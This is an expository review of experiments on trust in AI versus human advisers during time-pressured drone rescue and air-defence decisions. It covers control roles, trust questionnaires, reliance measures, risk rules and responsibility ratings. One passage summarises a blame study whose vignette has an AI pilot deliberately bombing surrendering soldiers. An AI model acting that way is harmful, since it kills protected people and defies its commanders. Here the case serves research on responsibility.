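# Trust in AI and human advice under time pressure: rescue and military experiments with operators and supervisors

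## The decision, the two human roles, and how trust is measured

Rescue services and armed forces increasingly use decision-support systems, software that analyses data and proposes a course of action for a person to accept or reject. Some proposals are about whom to rescue or where a strike will kill the fewest bystanders, and the person may have only seconds to respond. A few experiments examine how much people trust such proposals, whether they would trust a human expert more, and whether it matters if the person makes the decision or can only stop it.

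*Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) uses a scenario developed with Swiss defence and civil protection specialists. After an explosion at a chemical factory, toxic gas is slowly spreading. An operator has a drone carrying a limited number of gas masks, and it can reach only one location in time. The screen lists three locations: one with 34 people and an 83% chance of saving them, one with 87 people and a 51% chance, and one with 92 people and a 48% chance. A human expert or an AI system has recommended one of them, and the operator has 30 seconds to decide.

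### What happens if the operator does nothing

Suppose the adviser names the location with 87 people. Under operational control, also called human-in-the-loop, this is only a recommendation. The drone waits while the operator compares the three locations and picks one. If the 30 seconds run out first, the drone stays where it is and nobody gets a mask.

Under supervisory control, or human-on-the-loop, the drone will go to the adviser's choice, the 87 people, unless the operator vetoes it or picks another location before the deadline. The screen can look almost the same as before, but if the operator freezes or is still doing the arithmetic when time runs out, the drone now leaves for the adviser's location.

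The two roles therefore differ in what happens when the human does nothing. Sheridan and Verplank's ranking of automation, reproduced in *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024), puts the same boundary between its fifth and sixth levels. At level five, the computer carries out its chosen action only if the human approves. At level six, it tells the human "in plenty of time to stop it" and goes ahead unless the human intervenes. Thirty seconds may not be enough time for that. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) recommend human-in-the-loop arrangements for decisions with long gaps between them, and human-on-the-loop arrangements where people may be too slow. On that advice, a shorter deadline pushes an organisation towards supervisory control, the role in which a slow operator leaves the most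 to the computer.

Experiments do not always give the two roles different defaults. Tolmeijer and colleagues preset the expert's option in both roles and asked participants to choose another if they disagreed. They also excluded the 47 people who did not decide in time from the analysis, which weakens their finding that the role made no difference to trust.

The vocabulary is also confusing because human-factors research (the study of how people work with machines) uses "supervisory control" much more broadly. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, apply it to any operator who oversees a highly capable automated system, and they write of "a supervising human in the loop". By that definition, a person who must approve every action is also a supervisor. Tsamados and colleagues use "operational human control" for everything operators do to keep a running system effective,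 including supervision. Because the same two labels can mean nearly opposite things in two papers, the safest way to tell which role a paper means is to check what happens when the person stays silent.

### A machine that checks the human

In both roles, the adviser speaks first and the human responds. Christen, Burri and colleagues (2023), in *Who is controlling whom?*, ask whether this order is right. They divide a mission into an oversight level, where a commander chooses among tactics, and an operative level, where a person or machine carries them out. When a drone maps a disaster area, for example, its speed and height are set at the operative level, while the commander decides at the oversight level whether to fly over again in the hope of finding more victims.

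A human or an AI can occupy either level, which makes four configurations. Humans on both levels form an ordinary chain of command. A human overseeing an AI is what most people mean by "meaningful human control". In the paper's example, a defence system selects where to bring down a bomb-carrying drone heading for a stadium, and an operator confirms or vetoes the spot. The paper does not discuss AI overseeing AI, which was too distant a prospect in 2023. Christen and colleagues want people to consider the fourth configuration, an AI overseeing a human. In this version, the software shows the hostile drone's predicted path and the possible crash sites but makes no recommendation, and the operator decides. The system intervenes only if it detects signs of an error caused by stress, or a plainly wrong decision.

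They have two reasons. The first is that people are bad at predicting when an AI will fail. In an experiment with a lunar lander game, participants watched the start of recorded landings and predicted the outcome correctly 68% of the time for a human pilot and 58% for an AI, without noticing that they did worse on the AI. The second is that the supervisor can be blamed for the AI's mistakes. Suppose the AI chooses to crash the hostile drone in a park because its data show few people there, and a hurried supervisor lets the choice stand. If a kindergarten is holding a garden party in the park, the supervisor takes the blame for a decision that he or she could hardly have second-guessed.

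The kindergarten story only partly supports the proposal. With the order reversed, the operator sees the children and aims elsewhere, and the AI then recommends the park instead. This makes it clearer who is responsible, but the operator has to deal with an extra message, containing bad advice, before the deadline. The lander experiment does not settle the matter either. As Christen and colleagues acknowledge, it tested whether people can foresee a machine's failures, while the proposal needs a machine that can foresee people's failures.

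A narrow version of the idea is already in use on F-16 fighters. Hobbs and Li describe a system that takes the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and they credit it with saving 13 pilots. Everyone agrees that flying into the ground is a mistake, but there is no such clear standard for choosing between a park and a busier street.

### Trust and reliance

In any of these arrangements, a researcher can record what the operator believes about the adviser and what the operator does with the advice. Trust is the belief that the adviser will help one reach a goal in an uncertain situation. Reliance is how the operator acts on the advice, whether by following it, overriding it or letting it stand. Tolmeijer and colleagues explain that economists instead speak of trust when the risk is that another person might act selfishly, and of reliance when the risk is that a person or thing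 might make a mistake.

How much people trust a source of advice and how much they rely on it can easily differ. An operator with five seconds left may follow software they distrust because there is no time for anything else. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) list saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risks among the other influences on reliance. Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the evidence in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and found that the correlation across people was on average quite low, so those who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. In the experiment behind *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, participants depended more on a system that was improving and less on one that was getting worse, while the trust they reported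 stayed flat. In a small interview study, *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), some students trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI.

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites some work in which trust questionnaires and behaviour agreed closely, and other work in which they did not. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) hypothesizes that the trust a person reports after one decision predicts whether they will accept the AI's answer on the next. This could be true even if Patton and Wickens are right, because a person's decisions could follow changes in their own trust during a session without more trusting people relying more than others. Either way, researchers cannot use trust scores in place of a record of decisions.

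### The trust questionnaire

Tolmeijer and colleagues measured the belief with the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which Ullman and Malle designed for both robots and humans (*MDMT*, 2019). Participants rate an adviser on 16 words or short phrases, from 0 ("not at all") to 7 ("very"). Eight concern ability and dependability, such as "skilled", "meticulous" and "predictable", and their average rating is capacity trust. The other eight concern character, such as "principled", "candid" and "has integrity", and their average is moral trust.

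The split between trusting an agent to complete a task and trusting it not to put one at risk came from data as much as from theory. Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, describe giving people 62 trust-related words and asking which kind of trust each word had more to do with. They expected two clusters and got four: reliable, capable, ethical and sincere. In use, the four tend to merge into two. *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019), a study with 798 participants, found that two groups, reliable-capable and ethical-sincere, fitted the answers best. A later version of the questionnaire has 20 items and adds benevolence.

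The distinction between capacity and character matters a great deal for a weapon. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, imagines a targeting system that finds and hits enemy vehicles every time but ignores the civilians standing next to them. It would deserve high capacity trust and very little moral trust. A system with safeguards might strike less reliably because the safeguards sometimes stop it from firing.

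Every item also has a "Does Not Fit" option, for people who think a word like "sincere" can't describe a program. Items marked this way count as missing, and the score is the average of the rest. This is sensible, but it can change whether the AI or the human scores higher. Suppose a participant gives an AI 6 on all eight capacity words, gives it 3 on two moral words and marks the other six as not fitting. The average of the ten answers is (8 × 6 + 2 × 3) / 10 = 5.4. If the same participant gives a human expert 5 on everything, the AI scores higher on overall trust. Had the participant rated the AI 3 on all eight moral words, its average would have been 4.5, and the human would have scored higher. The Zurich participants marked moral words as not fitting far more often for the AI, so the two subscales are more informative than the total.

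It is less clear how well the scores predict anything in a real mission. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024), an entry in a catalogue of robot questionnaires, notes that the developers reported reliability, meaning that people answer related items consistently, but no test of validity. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects that the developers tested the scale on sentences describing a robot's behaviour, so the results may not apply to people working with one. Malle and Ullman agree that the scale needs more validation. They also cite one study in which news about an agent's kindness changed the benevolence score more than the others, so the subscales can measure different things.

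### Counting what people do

Measures of reliance look simpler, but their definitions vary. The agreement fraction is the share of decisions that match the advice. The switching rate is the share of decisions a person changes after seeing the advice, so the person must answer both before and after seeing it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) counts only the cases in which person and system disagreed at first, and measures how often the person then adopted the system's answer. Tolmeijer and colleagues use "switching" for a move away from the expert's proposal, so a high rate in their study indicates resistance to the advice rather than reliance on it.

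A 30-second mission also leaves little time to ask for two answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which 20 used the two-step procedure and 20 used novices as participants.

None of these rates takes account of whether the advice was any good. Once it does, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
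|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance, possibly algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance, possibly automation bias | Correct rejection |

Under supervisory control, letting the adviser's choice stand counts as following it, so an operator who has stopped paying attention will appear to trust the adviser highly.

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice when one could have known it was wrong. An operator who had no way to spot the error is not showing automation bias. Tsamados and colleagues note that a long run of good performance makes people more inclined to accept a system's output uncritically. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error: rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, or preferring a human source that is no better. It often follows a visible mistake by the machine. Hobbs and Li cite a pilot who thought that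 a single mistake by the F-16's ground-avoidance system would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Some studies find neither error but a preference for the machine's advice, which researchers call algorithmic appreciation.

A high following rate does not distinguish between these. For example, suppose an adviser is right in 90 of 100 decisions between two options. Operator A follows the 90 right recommendations and rejects the 10 wrong ones, getting every decision right. Operator B rejects 10 right recommendations and follows the other 90, including all 10 wrong ones, and gets 80 decisions right. Both follow the advice 90% of the time. An operator who followed every recommendation would get 90 decisions right, which might be the best anyone could do with no time to check.

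There is a further problem, which is that people often agree with advice because they had already reached the same answer. To isolate the effect of the advice, some researchers look only at cases where the person's first answer and the advice differ, one being right and the other wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the outcomes, and two ratios follow from them:

- Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the person corrected on right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice.
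- Relative self-reliance = right first answers that the person kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice.

An operator who can tell good advice from bad scores close to 1 on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. An operator who always adopts the AI's advice scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance.

All of this assumes that somebody knows the right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that moral advice may have no single correct answer, as in the gas scenario. An operator who wants to be as sure as possible of saving someone will send the drone to the 34 people, while one who wants to save as many as possible on average will send it to the 87. Neither has made an error, so neither decision fits in the table. An experiment can still offer equally good advice from a human and from a machine and see whether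 people treat the two alike. This tests for algorithm aversion without requiring anyone to say where the drone should have gone.

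## Saving more people or being surer of saving some

An operator who sends the gas masks to the 34 people and one who sends them to the 87 are following different rules. Multiplying the number of people at a location by the probability that they survive gives the expected lives saved, the average result if the same mission ran many times:

- 34 people at 83%: 34 × 0.83 = 28.2
- 87 people at 51%: 87 × 0.51 = 44.4
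- 92 people at 48%: 92 × 0.48 = 44.2

An operator who maximises expected lives saved goes to the 87 people. The probability rule is to choose the option most likely to succeed, however many people are involved, so following it means going to the 34. This saves about 16 fewer lives on average but raises the chance of success by 32 percentage points.

Neither rule favours the group of 92, but the difference in expected lives saved is small. The headcounts on the screen are estimates, and if the group of 87 were really 86, its expected lives saved would drop to 43.9, below the figure for the group of 92. Few people could work this out in 30 seconds. Tolmeijer and colleagues chose the dilemmas that people in a pretest had disagreed about most, and they acknowledge that some may have been harder to calculate than others.

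### The same numbers with a bomb

Other participants in the Zurich study joined an air defence team and had to choose where to shoot down a bomb-carrying drone before it reached a full football stadium. Shooting it down carried an 83% chance of killing 34 people at one location, a 51% chance of killing 87 at another and a 48% chance of killing 92 at the third.

The products are the same as before, but they now represent expected deaths, so an operator who wants the fewest expected deaths chooses the location with 34 people. An operator who wants the best chance that nobody dies chooses the location with 92 people, where that chance is 52%, compared with 17% at the location with 34. The location with 87 people, which had the most expected lives saved in the rescue, now has the most expected deaths.

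Caution also works differently in the two scenarios. In the rescue, an operator who strongly wants to avoid total failure goes to the 34 and accepts a lower average number of people saved. In the bomb scenario, going to the 34 gives both the lowest average harm and the least harmful worst case, and an operator who goes to the 92 risks greater harm for a chance of causing none.

### One shared fate or many separate ones

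"An 83% chance of saving 34 people" can mean that all 34 live or die together, as when the only doubt is whether the drone will arrive before the gas. It can also mean that each person has a separate 83% chance, as when the drone is sure to arrive in time but some masks leak. The Zurich instructions used the phrase "the chance that they can be rescued", which fits both readings.

If n people each survive with probability p, the average number of survivors is the same whether they all live or die together or their fates are independent. The standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance between a result and the average) is n√(p(1−p)) in the first case and √(np(1−p)) in the second.

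| | 34 people, 83% | 87 people, 51% | 92 people, 48% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | 28.2 | 44.4 | 44.2 |
| Standard deviation, shared fate | 12.8 | 43.5 | 46.0 |
| Standard deviation, independent fates | 2.2 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Chance that nobody survives, shared fate | 17% | 49% | 52% |
| Chance that nobody survives, independent fates | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

If each person's survival is independent of the others', there is hardly a dilemma. Going to the location with 87 people saves about 44 of them and has a 98% chance of saving at least 35, which is more than the other operator could save at best. Someone is practically certain to survive at every location, so wanting to save at least somebody is no reason to prefer the location with 34. The bomb scenario also becomes easy, because some people will almost certainly die wherever the drone comes down, and the fewest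 die at the location with 34.

The probability rule therefore makes sense only if everyone at a location shares the same fate. Two participants with identical values could choose different locations because they read the sentence differently, and the reason would not be clear from their decisions alone.

### How little the extra lives would have to count

If the whole group lives or dies together, one way to describe an operator's attitude to risk is to give the rescue of n people a value of n to the power a. With a = 1, every life adds the same amount, and the operator maximises expected lives saved. With a = 0, the operator cares only whether anyone survives, which is the probability rule. When a is between 0 and 1, each additional life adds value, but less than the one before.

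The 34 beats the 87 when

0.83 × 34^a > 0.51 × 87^a

Dividing and taking logarithms gives a < ln(0.83/0.51) / ln(87/34), or about 0.52. At a = 0.52, saving 100 people is only about 11 times as good as saving one. So an operator who calculates correctly and still goes to the 34 is far from treating lives equally, unless something besides the number of survivors matters to them. The 92 becomes the best choice only when a exceeds about 1.08, which means each extra life counts for slightly more than the last.

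The same formula can measure how bad deaths are in the bomb scenario. The 92 is the least bad location when a is below about 0.55, and the 34 is when a is above that. No value of a justifies choosing the 87.

### The disease problem

People's choice between saving some lives for certain and gambling on saving everyone can depend on whether the outcomes are worded as lives saved or deaths. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. In this group, 72% chose the sure programme. A second group of 155 chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a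 two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Of these, 78% chose the gamble. The two groups had the same options in different words, and all four programmes save 200 people on average.

They explain this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and become less sensitive to further changes as they move away from it. With any exponent a between 0 and 1, saving 200 for certain is worth more than a one-third chance of saving 600, and the certain death of 400 is worse than a two-thirds chance of losing 600. The choice changes because the reference point moves from "everyone dies" to "everyone lives", even though the person's attitude stays the same.

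The gas scenario is open to the same shift. There are 213 people at the three locations. If everyone the drone does not reach dies, going to the 34 means an 83% chance of 179 deaths and a 17% chance of 213. Going to the 87 means a 51% chance of 126 deaths and a 49% chance of 213. An operator with a = 0.5 who thinks about people saved prefers the 34. If the same operator thinks about people lost, the 87 is better. Tolmeijer and colleagues deliberately left vague what would happen without a rescue, so participants could start from either point. (The bomb scenario is not a rewording of this kind, because there the operator's own action kills people.)

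Some researchers think the disease problem shows less than it seems to. The psychologist David Mandel argued that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". On that reading, the sure programme is better in the first version than in the second, where at least 400 die, so it is sensible to answer differently. When he asked participants how they had understood the numbers, 64% said "at least". He also ran the problem with and without the word "exactly". Without it, 58% chose the sure programme when the wording was about saving people and 26% when it was about people dying. With it, 59% and 43% did. The gap halved, but with about 38 people per condition the reduction was not statistically significant.

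In the blog post *Exactly*, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (posting as Joe and Leif, 2013) repeated the procedure with about 98 people per condition and found a strong effect of wording even with "exactly". They add that their colleague Uri Simonsohn uses "exactly" in a yearly classroom version. Over two years, with 250 students, 63% chose the sure option when it was worded as saving 200 people, and 25% when it was worded as letting 400 die.

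This is good evidence that the ambiguity does not explain the whole effect. Mandel also found that the effect disappeared when the problem stated both how many would live and how many would die, a finding the replication did not address. But stating both numbers no longer leads the reader to focus on only survivors or only deaths, so this result also fits Tversky and Kahneman's account.

It is less clear how much of this applies to the drone operator. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* notes that the effects change when the probabilities are low, or when people see percentages of lives instead of counts. The disease problem also includes a certain option, which the gas scenario lacks, and certainty itself affects people's choices. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's questions, most people found a sure loss of 75 lives worse than an 80% chance of losing 100. When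 both probabilities were cut to a tenth, most preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 to an 8% chance of losing 100. The 72% who wanted to save 200 people for certain might have taken more risk if every programme could have failed.

### Later experiments on risking lives

In *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, Yeo asked people what is morally right rather than what they favour. In one case, a captain in a storm finds 50 people on an island and can either save exactly 45 of them, chosen by lottery, or attempt a rescue with a 90% chance of saving all 50 and a 10% chance of saving none. Participants said whether the captain was required to take the sure option, required to take the gamble, or permitted to do either. Other participants judged a gas leak in a factory, where a bystander could spread the gas over everyone or concentrate it on a few.

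In both scenarios, the fewest people said that one must take the sure option. Lowering the gamble's chance of success from 90% to 10%, and the sure option to five people, made no clear difference. This looks very different from the disease problem, where 72% chose the sure option, but Yeo described the outcomes in full and let people answer "either is permitted". Some who gave that answer would have chosen the sure option if forced to pick. The sample is also weak, because about half of the 400 people Yeo recruited online failed an attention check, leaving 201.

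Taheri and Wang (2018), in *Eliciting Public Risk Preferences in Emergency Situations*, found a leaning towards risk when they asked about rescues from fires, air crashes and accidents at sea. Participants' willingness to save one more life did not decline significantly as more people were in danger, so caring less about each further death does not seem to explain this leaning. In a second set of experiments, most participants felt each additional death more strongly than the last, which should make them cautious, but they also treated bad outcomes as less likely than the stated probabilities. In the gas scenario, someone who does this would treat the 49% chance of failure at the location with 87 people as smaller than it is. They could then choose that location out of optimism as well as out of a commitment to expected lives.

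People may also handle probabilities differently when they cause the harm. *Beyond killing one to save five* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied dilemmas in which saving some people means killing others. It found that moral judgments closely followed the ratio of expected lives saved to expected lives ended when the harm was uncertain, but departed from expected value when the rescue was uncertain.

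For the stadium, the ratio favours the location with the 34. With 10,000 spectators, shooting the drone down at that location saves about 354 people per expected death, compared with about 225 at each of the other locations. If the finding carries over, participants' choices in the bomb scenario should stay closer to expected deaths than choices in the gas scenario do to expected lives.

These questionnaires don't reproduce the pressure of a mission. *Trolley dilemma in the sky* (Christen, Narvaez and colleagues, 2021) came closer by putting 172 civilian students and 75 US Air Force cadets at the controls of a simulated drone. In the military version, a missile is already on its way to five suspected terrorists when the pilot learns by radio that they are friendly soldiers. The pilot has ten seconds to redirect the missile to a place where it will kill one person. In the firefighting version,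 the missile carries water and five firefighters have walked into its path. A control group only chose whether to photograph five people or one.

Most pilots redirected the missile from five people to one when that one person was a peer. Fewer did so when the person was a commander, and fewer still when it was a member of their own family, and those who did redirect took longer to decide. Civilians were much more willing to sacrifice the family member in the firefighting version than in the military one. Pilots who usually redirected tended to cite the greater good, while the others talked about who the victim was. Expected lives saved cannot explain these differences, because the choice was between five lives and one in every mission.

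Civilians and cadets behaved much alike, but the study had too few cadets to reliably find a difference. Christen and colleagues estimated that they needed 52 participants per group to detect a medium-sized effect, but only 22 cadets flew the military version and 26 the firefighting one. The victims also appeared in the same order for everyone, so some of the decline could be due to repetition. A pilot who did nothing for ten seconds let the five die, so the data do not distinguish pilots who refused to kill the one from those who froze.

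In other dilemmas, soldiers and civilians do choose differently. *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* reports an experiment in which participants took the role of a deployed unit's commander and decided whether to let civilians fleeing shellfire into the camp. About 80% of the military participants refused them entry, while the civilian participants were split about evenly. Students may therefore not choose as a trained operator would.

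### Should the operator maximise expected lives?

The simplest argument for choosing a less certain option is that it can save more people on average. *Expected Utility Maximization*, a chapter on the website utilitarianism.net, compares a charity that will certainly save one patient with a charity that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second charity saves ten people on average, so it is the better use of the money even though it will probably save no one.

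This is easiest to accept when the same decision comes up many times. Suppose one rescue service always goes to the 87 and another always goes to the 34, and each mission saves either everyone in the group or no one. After one mission, the first service has a 51% chance of having saved more people. After ten missions the chance is about 87%, and after a hundred it is above 99.9%.

An operator faces at most one chemical factory explosion in a career, but the operator's service will face many similar decisions, and judging each one alone can lead to poor choices. Tversky and Kahneman gave people two choices about money side by side, and 73% chose a pair of options that was worse than another available pair whatever happened. When a different group saw each pair combined into a single option, all 86 people chose the better one.

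Repetition gives less assurance of saving anyone when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. After a hundred rounds of the 1% gamble, there is still a 37% chance that the charity has saved nobody. Some people also reject the idea of judging a gamble over many rounds, because saving people in next year's mission doesn't help those who die in this one.

Someone who favors maximizing the expected number of lives saved can answer by looking at each individual's chances. If the 213 people did not know which location they were at, each would have a 13% chance of survival if the drone went to the 34 and a 21% chance if it went to the 87. Everyone would choose in advance to send it to the 87. In the emergency, however, people know where they are, and the 34 can object that they are losing an 83% chance of survival so that others can have a 51% chance.

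Yeo lists several reasons philosophers have given for taking risks with lives, including spreading the chance of survival over more people and making chances more equal. The first is a reason to choose the location with 92 people, which neither rule selects in the rescue. The second is a reason to hold a lottery. If the operator had a 23% chance of drawing the group of 34, a 37% chance of drawing the 87 and a 40% chance of drawing the 92, all 213 people would have the same 19% chance of survival. The lottery would save 40.6 people on average, fewer than four below the maximum. That is a fairly small loss for equal treatment, although a rescue service might struggle to explain the lottery to the families.

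In favor of caution, Yeo mentions a duty to guard against the worst outcome. In the gas scenario that means nobody survives, which an operator may think is bad beyond the number of deaths. Going to the 34 is best only if total failure is at least as bad as losing about 50 additional lives, since avoiding the extra 32-point risk of failure has to outweigh 16 expected survivors. The calculation already includes the people who die, so the 50 would have to stand for some other harm, such as the operator's regret or the public's loss of confidence in the service.

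Another argument for caution is that rescuers should choose the safer plan because they do not know how much risk the people in danger would accept. This works for Yeo's captain, who is choosing between two plans for the same 50 people, but it is little help to the drone operator, because people at every location would want the drone to come to them.

The case for the 87 is therefore strongest when a service sets the rule before anyone knows who will be at which location.

 

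### When the operator and the adviser disagree

An operator who rejects a recommendation to go to the 87 may believe the adviser's numbers are wrong, or may accept all of them and prefer the probability rule. The decision looks the same in the data either way, but only an operator who thinks the numbers are wrong doubts the adviser's competence.

The advisers in the Zurich experiment followed each rule in half of their recommendations, so a participant who always applied the probability rule could have rejected up to half of the advice while still considering the adviser capable. Tolmeijer and colleagues did not analyse whether participants' own moral preferences affected how often they followed the advice. They recommend that advice for urgent decisions include the value behind it, such as maximising the expected number of people saved. An operator who sees that value next to the recommendation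 can reject it without concluding that the software has miscalculated.

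## The Zurich drone experiment: AI and human advisers with thirty seconds to decide

Tolmeijer and colleagues expected people to trust an AI less than a human expert with choices like these, and to follow its advice less often. Earlier studies had found that people accept machines more readily for tasks they see as objective, and deciding who gets the gas masks would probably seem subjective to them. The researchers also expected participants to hold the AI less responsible for the outcome. The results clearly supported only the prediction about responsibility.

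### Training the operators

The analysis included 428 of the about 850 people who considered taking part through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies. Their average age was 26, 59% were women, and 39% said they studied mathematics, probability theory or physics at university. Each received £3.75 for about half an hour.

The experiment was a video game developed with help from professional game designers. Participants joined either a civil protection team, which would deliver the masks, or an air defence team, which would shoot down the drone heading for the stadium. Half the groups worked under operational control and half under supervisory control, and assignment was random. A character called Captain Smith led each participant through a training mission that covered where the advice would appear and how to respond to it. Participants in both roles learned in training that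 they were ultimately responsible for the outcome.

Participants then answered a question about how their version worked. Supervisors, for example, had to know how to veto the expert's decision. The researchers removed the 141 people who answered incorrectly, three times as many as they removed for missing a deadline. Excluding them makes sense when comparing two roles, but the results therefore come from people who understood their role, and some operators in a real emergency might not.

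Each participant made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI, and the order of the two advisers was random. The two advisers' dilemmas were slight variations of each other. The researchers chose portraits for the advisers that people in a pretest had found about equally trustworthy, competent and just. Each adviser followed the probability rule in two of its four recommendations and expected value in the other two, and never recommended a clearly bad option. If participants treated the advisers differently, it was therefore mostly because one was presented as a person and the other as a machine.

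Participants rated everyone's responsibility after each set of four decisions, but they filled in the trust questionnaire only at the end, for both advisers at once. Rating the advisers together may have led participants to report differences they had not felt during the missions. Because the questionnaire came after the decisions, the scores also cannot show whether trust influenced those decisions. Participants may have adjusted their opinions of the advisers to fit how they had treated them.

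### Trust in the AI and the human expert

Participants gave the AI a higher score for capacity trust and overall trust, and the human expert a higher score for moral trust. The averages on the scale from 0 to 7 were as follows, with standard deviations in brackets:

| | AI | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Overall trust | 5.36 (1.1) | 5.11 (0.8) |
| Capacity trust | 5.66 (1.0) | 5.15 (0.9) |
| Moral trust | 4.46 (2.2) | 5.00 (1.2) |

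All three differences are statistically significant. The gap in capacity trust is about half a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a medium effect, and the other two are smaller. None of the scores was significantly affected by the participant's role, the story or the order of the advisers.

Participants had higher capacity trust in the AI, even though the human expert did everything the AI did. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that participants applied a "machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are more objective than people. They add that algorithm aversion often follows a visible error, and their AI made none.

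The "Does Not Fit" option makes the overall score less convincing. On average, about 121 participants said that a given moral word did not fit the AI, while about 45 said so of the human. For the capacity words, the averages were about 11 for the AI and 21 for the human. The AI's overall score therefore gives more weight to capacity, on which it did better. If capacity and moral trust each counted for half, the AI would score 5.06 and the human 5.08, so the AI's lead would disappear.

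The moral scores may also have a problem. Someone who marked all eight moral words as not fitting the AI has no moral score for it, and there were probably quite a few such people, since more than a quarter of participants rejected a typical moral word. Yet the test of moral trust has 854 degrees of freedom, a number that reflects how many scores went into it. That corresponds to 428 scores for each adviser, so the analysis must have given everyone a score, including people who rejected all eight words.

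Scoring these people as zero would have lowered the AI's average and spread out its scores, which do have an unusually large standard deviation. For example, if 15% of participants were scored as zero and the rest averaged 5.25 with a standard deviation of 1.2, the overall average would be 4.46 and the standard deviation 2.2, as in the table. In that case, people who thought moral words could apply to an AI would have trusted it slightly more than the human. This is only a guess about how the researchers handled the missing answers, which could change the moral result but would hardly affect the capacity result.

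Other evidence suggests that the moral gap is real. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021) used the same questionnaire with a story about a runaway train in a coal mine. A repairman can divert the train, killing one miner to save four, and asks a human or robot assistant for advice. Participants rated the human assistant 4.55 on average for moral trust and the robot 3.66. The researchers had excluded the 39% of people in the robot group who rejected the idea of blaming a robot, so the gap appeared even among those more willing to treat it as a moral agent.

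They found that the robot scored higher than the human on capacity trust when the advice was to divert the train (5.15 against 4.66). When the advice was to let the four miners die, the human scored slightly higher, though the evidence for that difference was inconclusive. The robot's lead therefore depended on what it recommended. The Zurich advisers never proposed a clearly bad option, and an AI that sometimes did might not have kept its higher capacity score.

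### Who is responsible

After the four decisions with the human expert, participants rated how morally responsible they held themselves and the expert for "the collateral damage", from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). After the four decisions with the AI, they rated themselves, the AI, its programmer and its seller.

| | Average responsibility |
|---|---|
| Human expert | 4.39 |
| AI | 2.64 |
| Programmer of the AI | 3.69 |
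| Seller of the AI | 3.81 |

Participants held the human expert more responsible than the AI by one standard deviation, a far larger gap than any of the differences in trust. They also held the expert more responsible than the programmer, but did not distinguish significantly between the programmer and the seller.

Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that when an AI replaces a human expert, part of the responsibility shifts to the people who make and sell it, but the ratings do not quite show this. They are not shares of a fixed total, since a participant could have given everybody a 7. The AI, programmer and seller together received 10.14 points, more than twice as many as the human expert. Participants were also not asked about the people behind the human expert, such as an instructor or employer, and might have given them a 3.7 as well.

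The wording of the question may also have left some participants unsure what damage it referred to. "Collateral damage" naturally describes people killed by the bomb, but in the rescue story the gas kills people whom the drone did not reach.

Participants held themselves equally responsible whichever adviser they had. This fits poorly with the idea that people use a machine or a human expert to escape responsibility. But they had just learned in Captain Smith's training that they were responsible in every case, so they may have been repeating that lesson.

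The researchers nevertheless warn that a person who works with an AI but has little control over it could become a scapegoat for its mistakes. They also presented this concern to the Swiss armed forces and procurement officials. In *Controlling Autonomous Systems in the Security Sector*, a report on the workshop, Schenk and Vörös (2022) write that Christen said moral responsibility stays with humans whether a human or an AI carries out the operation.

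A scapegoat is someone others blame, so asking observers is a better test of the concern. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, did this with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In their story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot deliberately bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Some participants read that the pilot was human, and others that it was an AI that could make its own decisions. Some philosophers argue that the AI version creates a responsibility gap, because the machine is not a moral agent and no human had enough control over it to deserve the blame.

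Participants did not see a responsibility gap. They blamed the general more for sending an AI than for sending a human pilot, which fits the scapegoat warning. They also blamed the AI itself, rating its blame significantly above the midpoint of the seven-point scale on average. They assigned the general and pilot about the same combined responsibility whether the pilot was human or AI. But they blamed the general who sent the AI less than they blamed a human pilot, so they did not move all of the pilot's blame to the nearest human.

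The AI adviser in Zurich scored 2.64, well below the middle of the same kind of scale. The difference is easy to explain, because the AI pilot committed a war crime on its own initiative, while the adviser proposed a defensible option that the participant could reject. Kneer and Christen also did not give participants the option of blaming a programmer or seller. Judgements about an AI's responsibility seem to depend heavily on what it did and on who else participants can blame.

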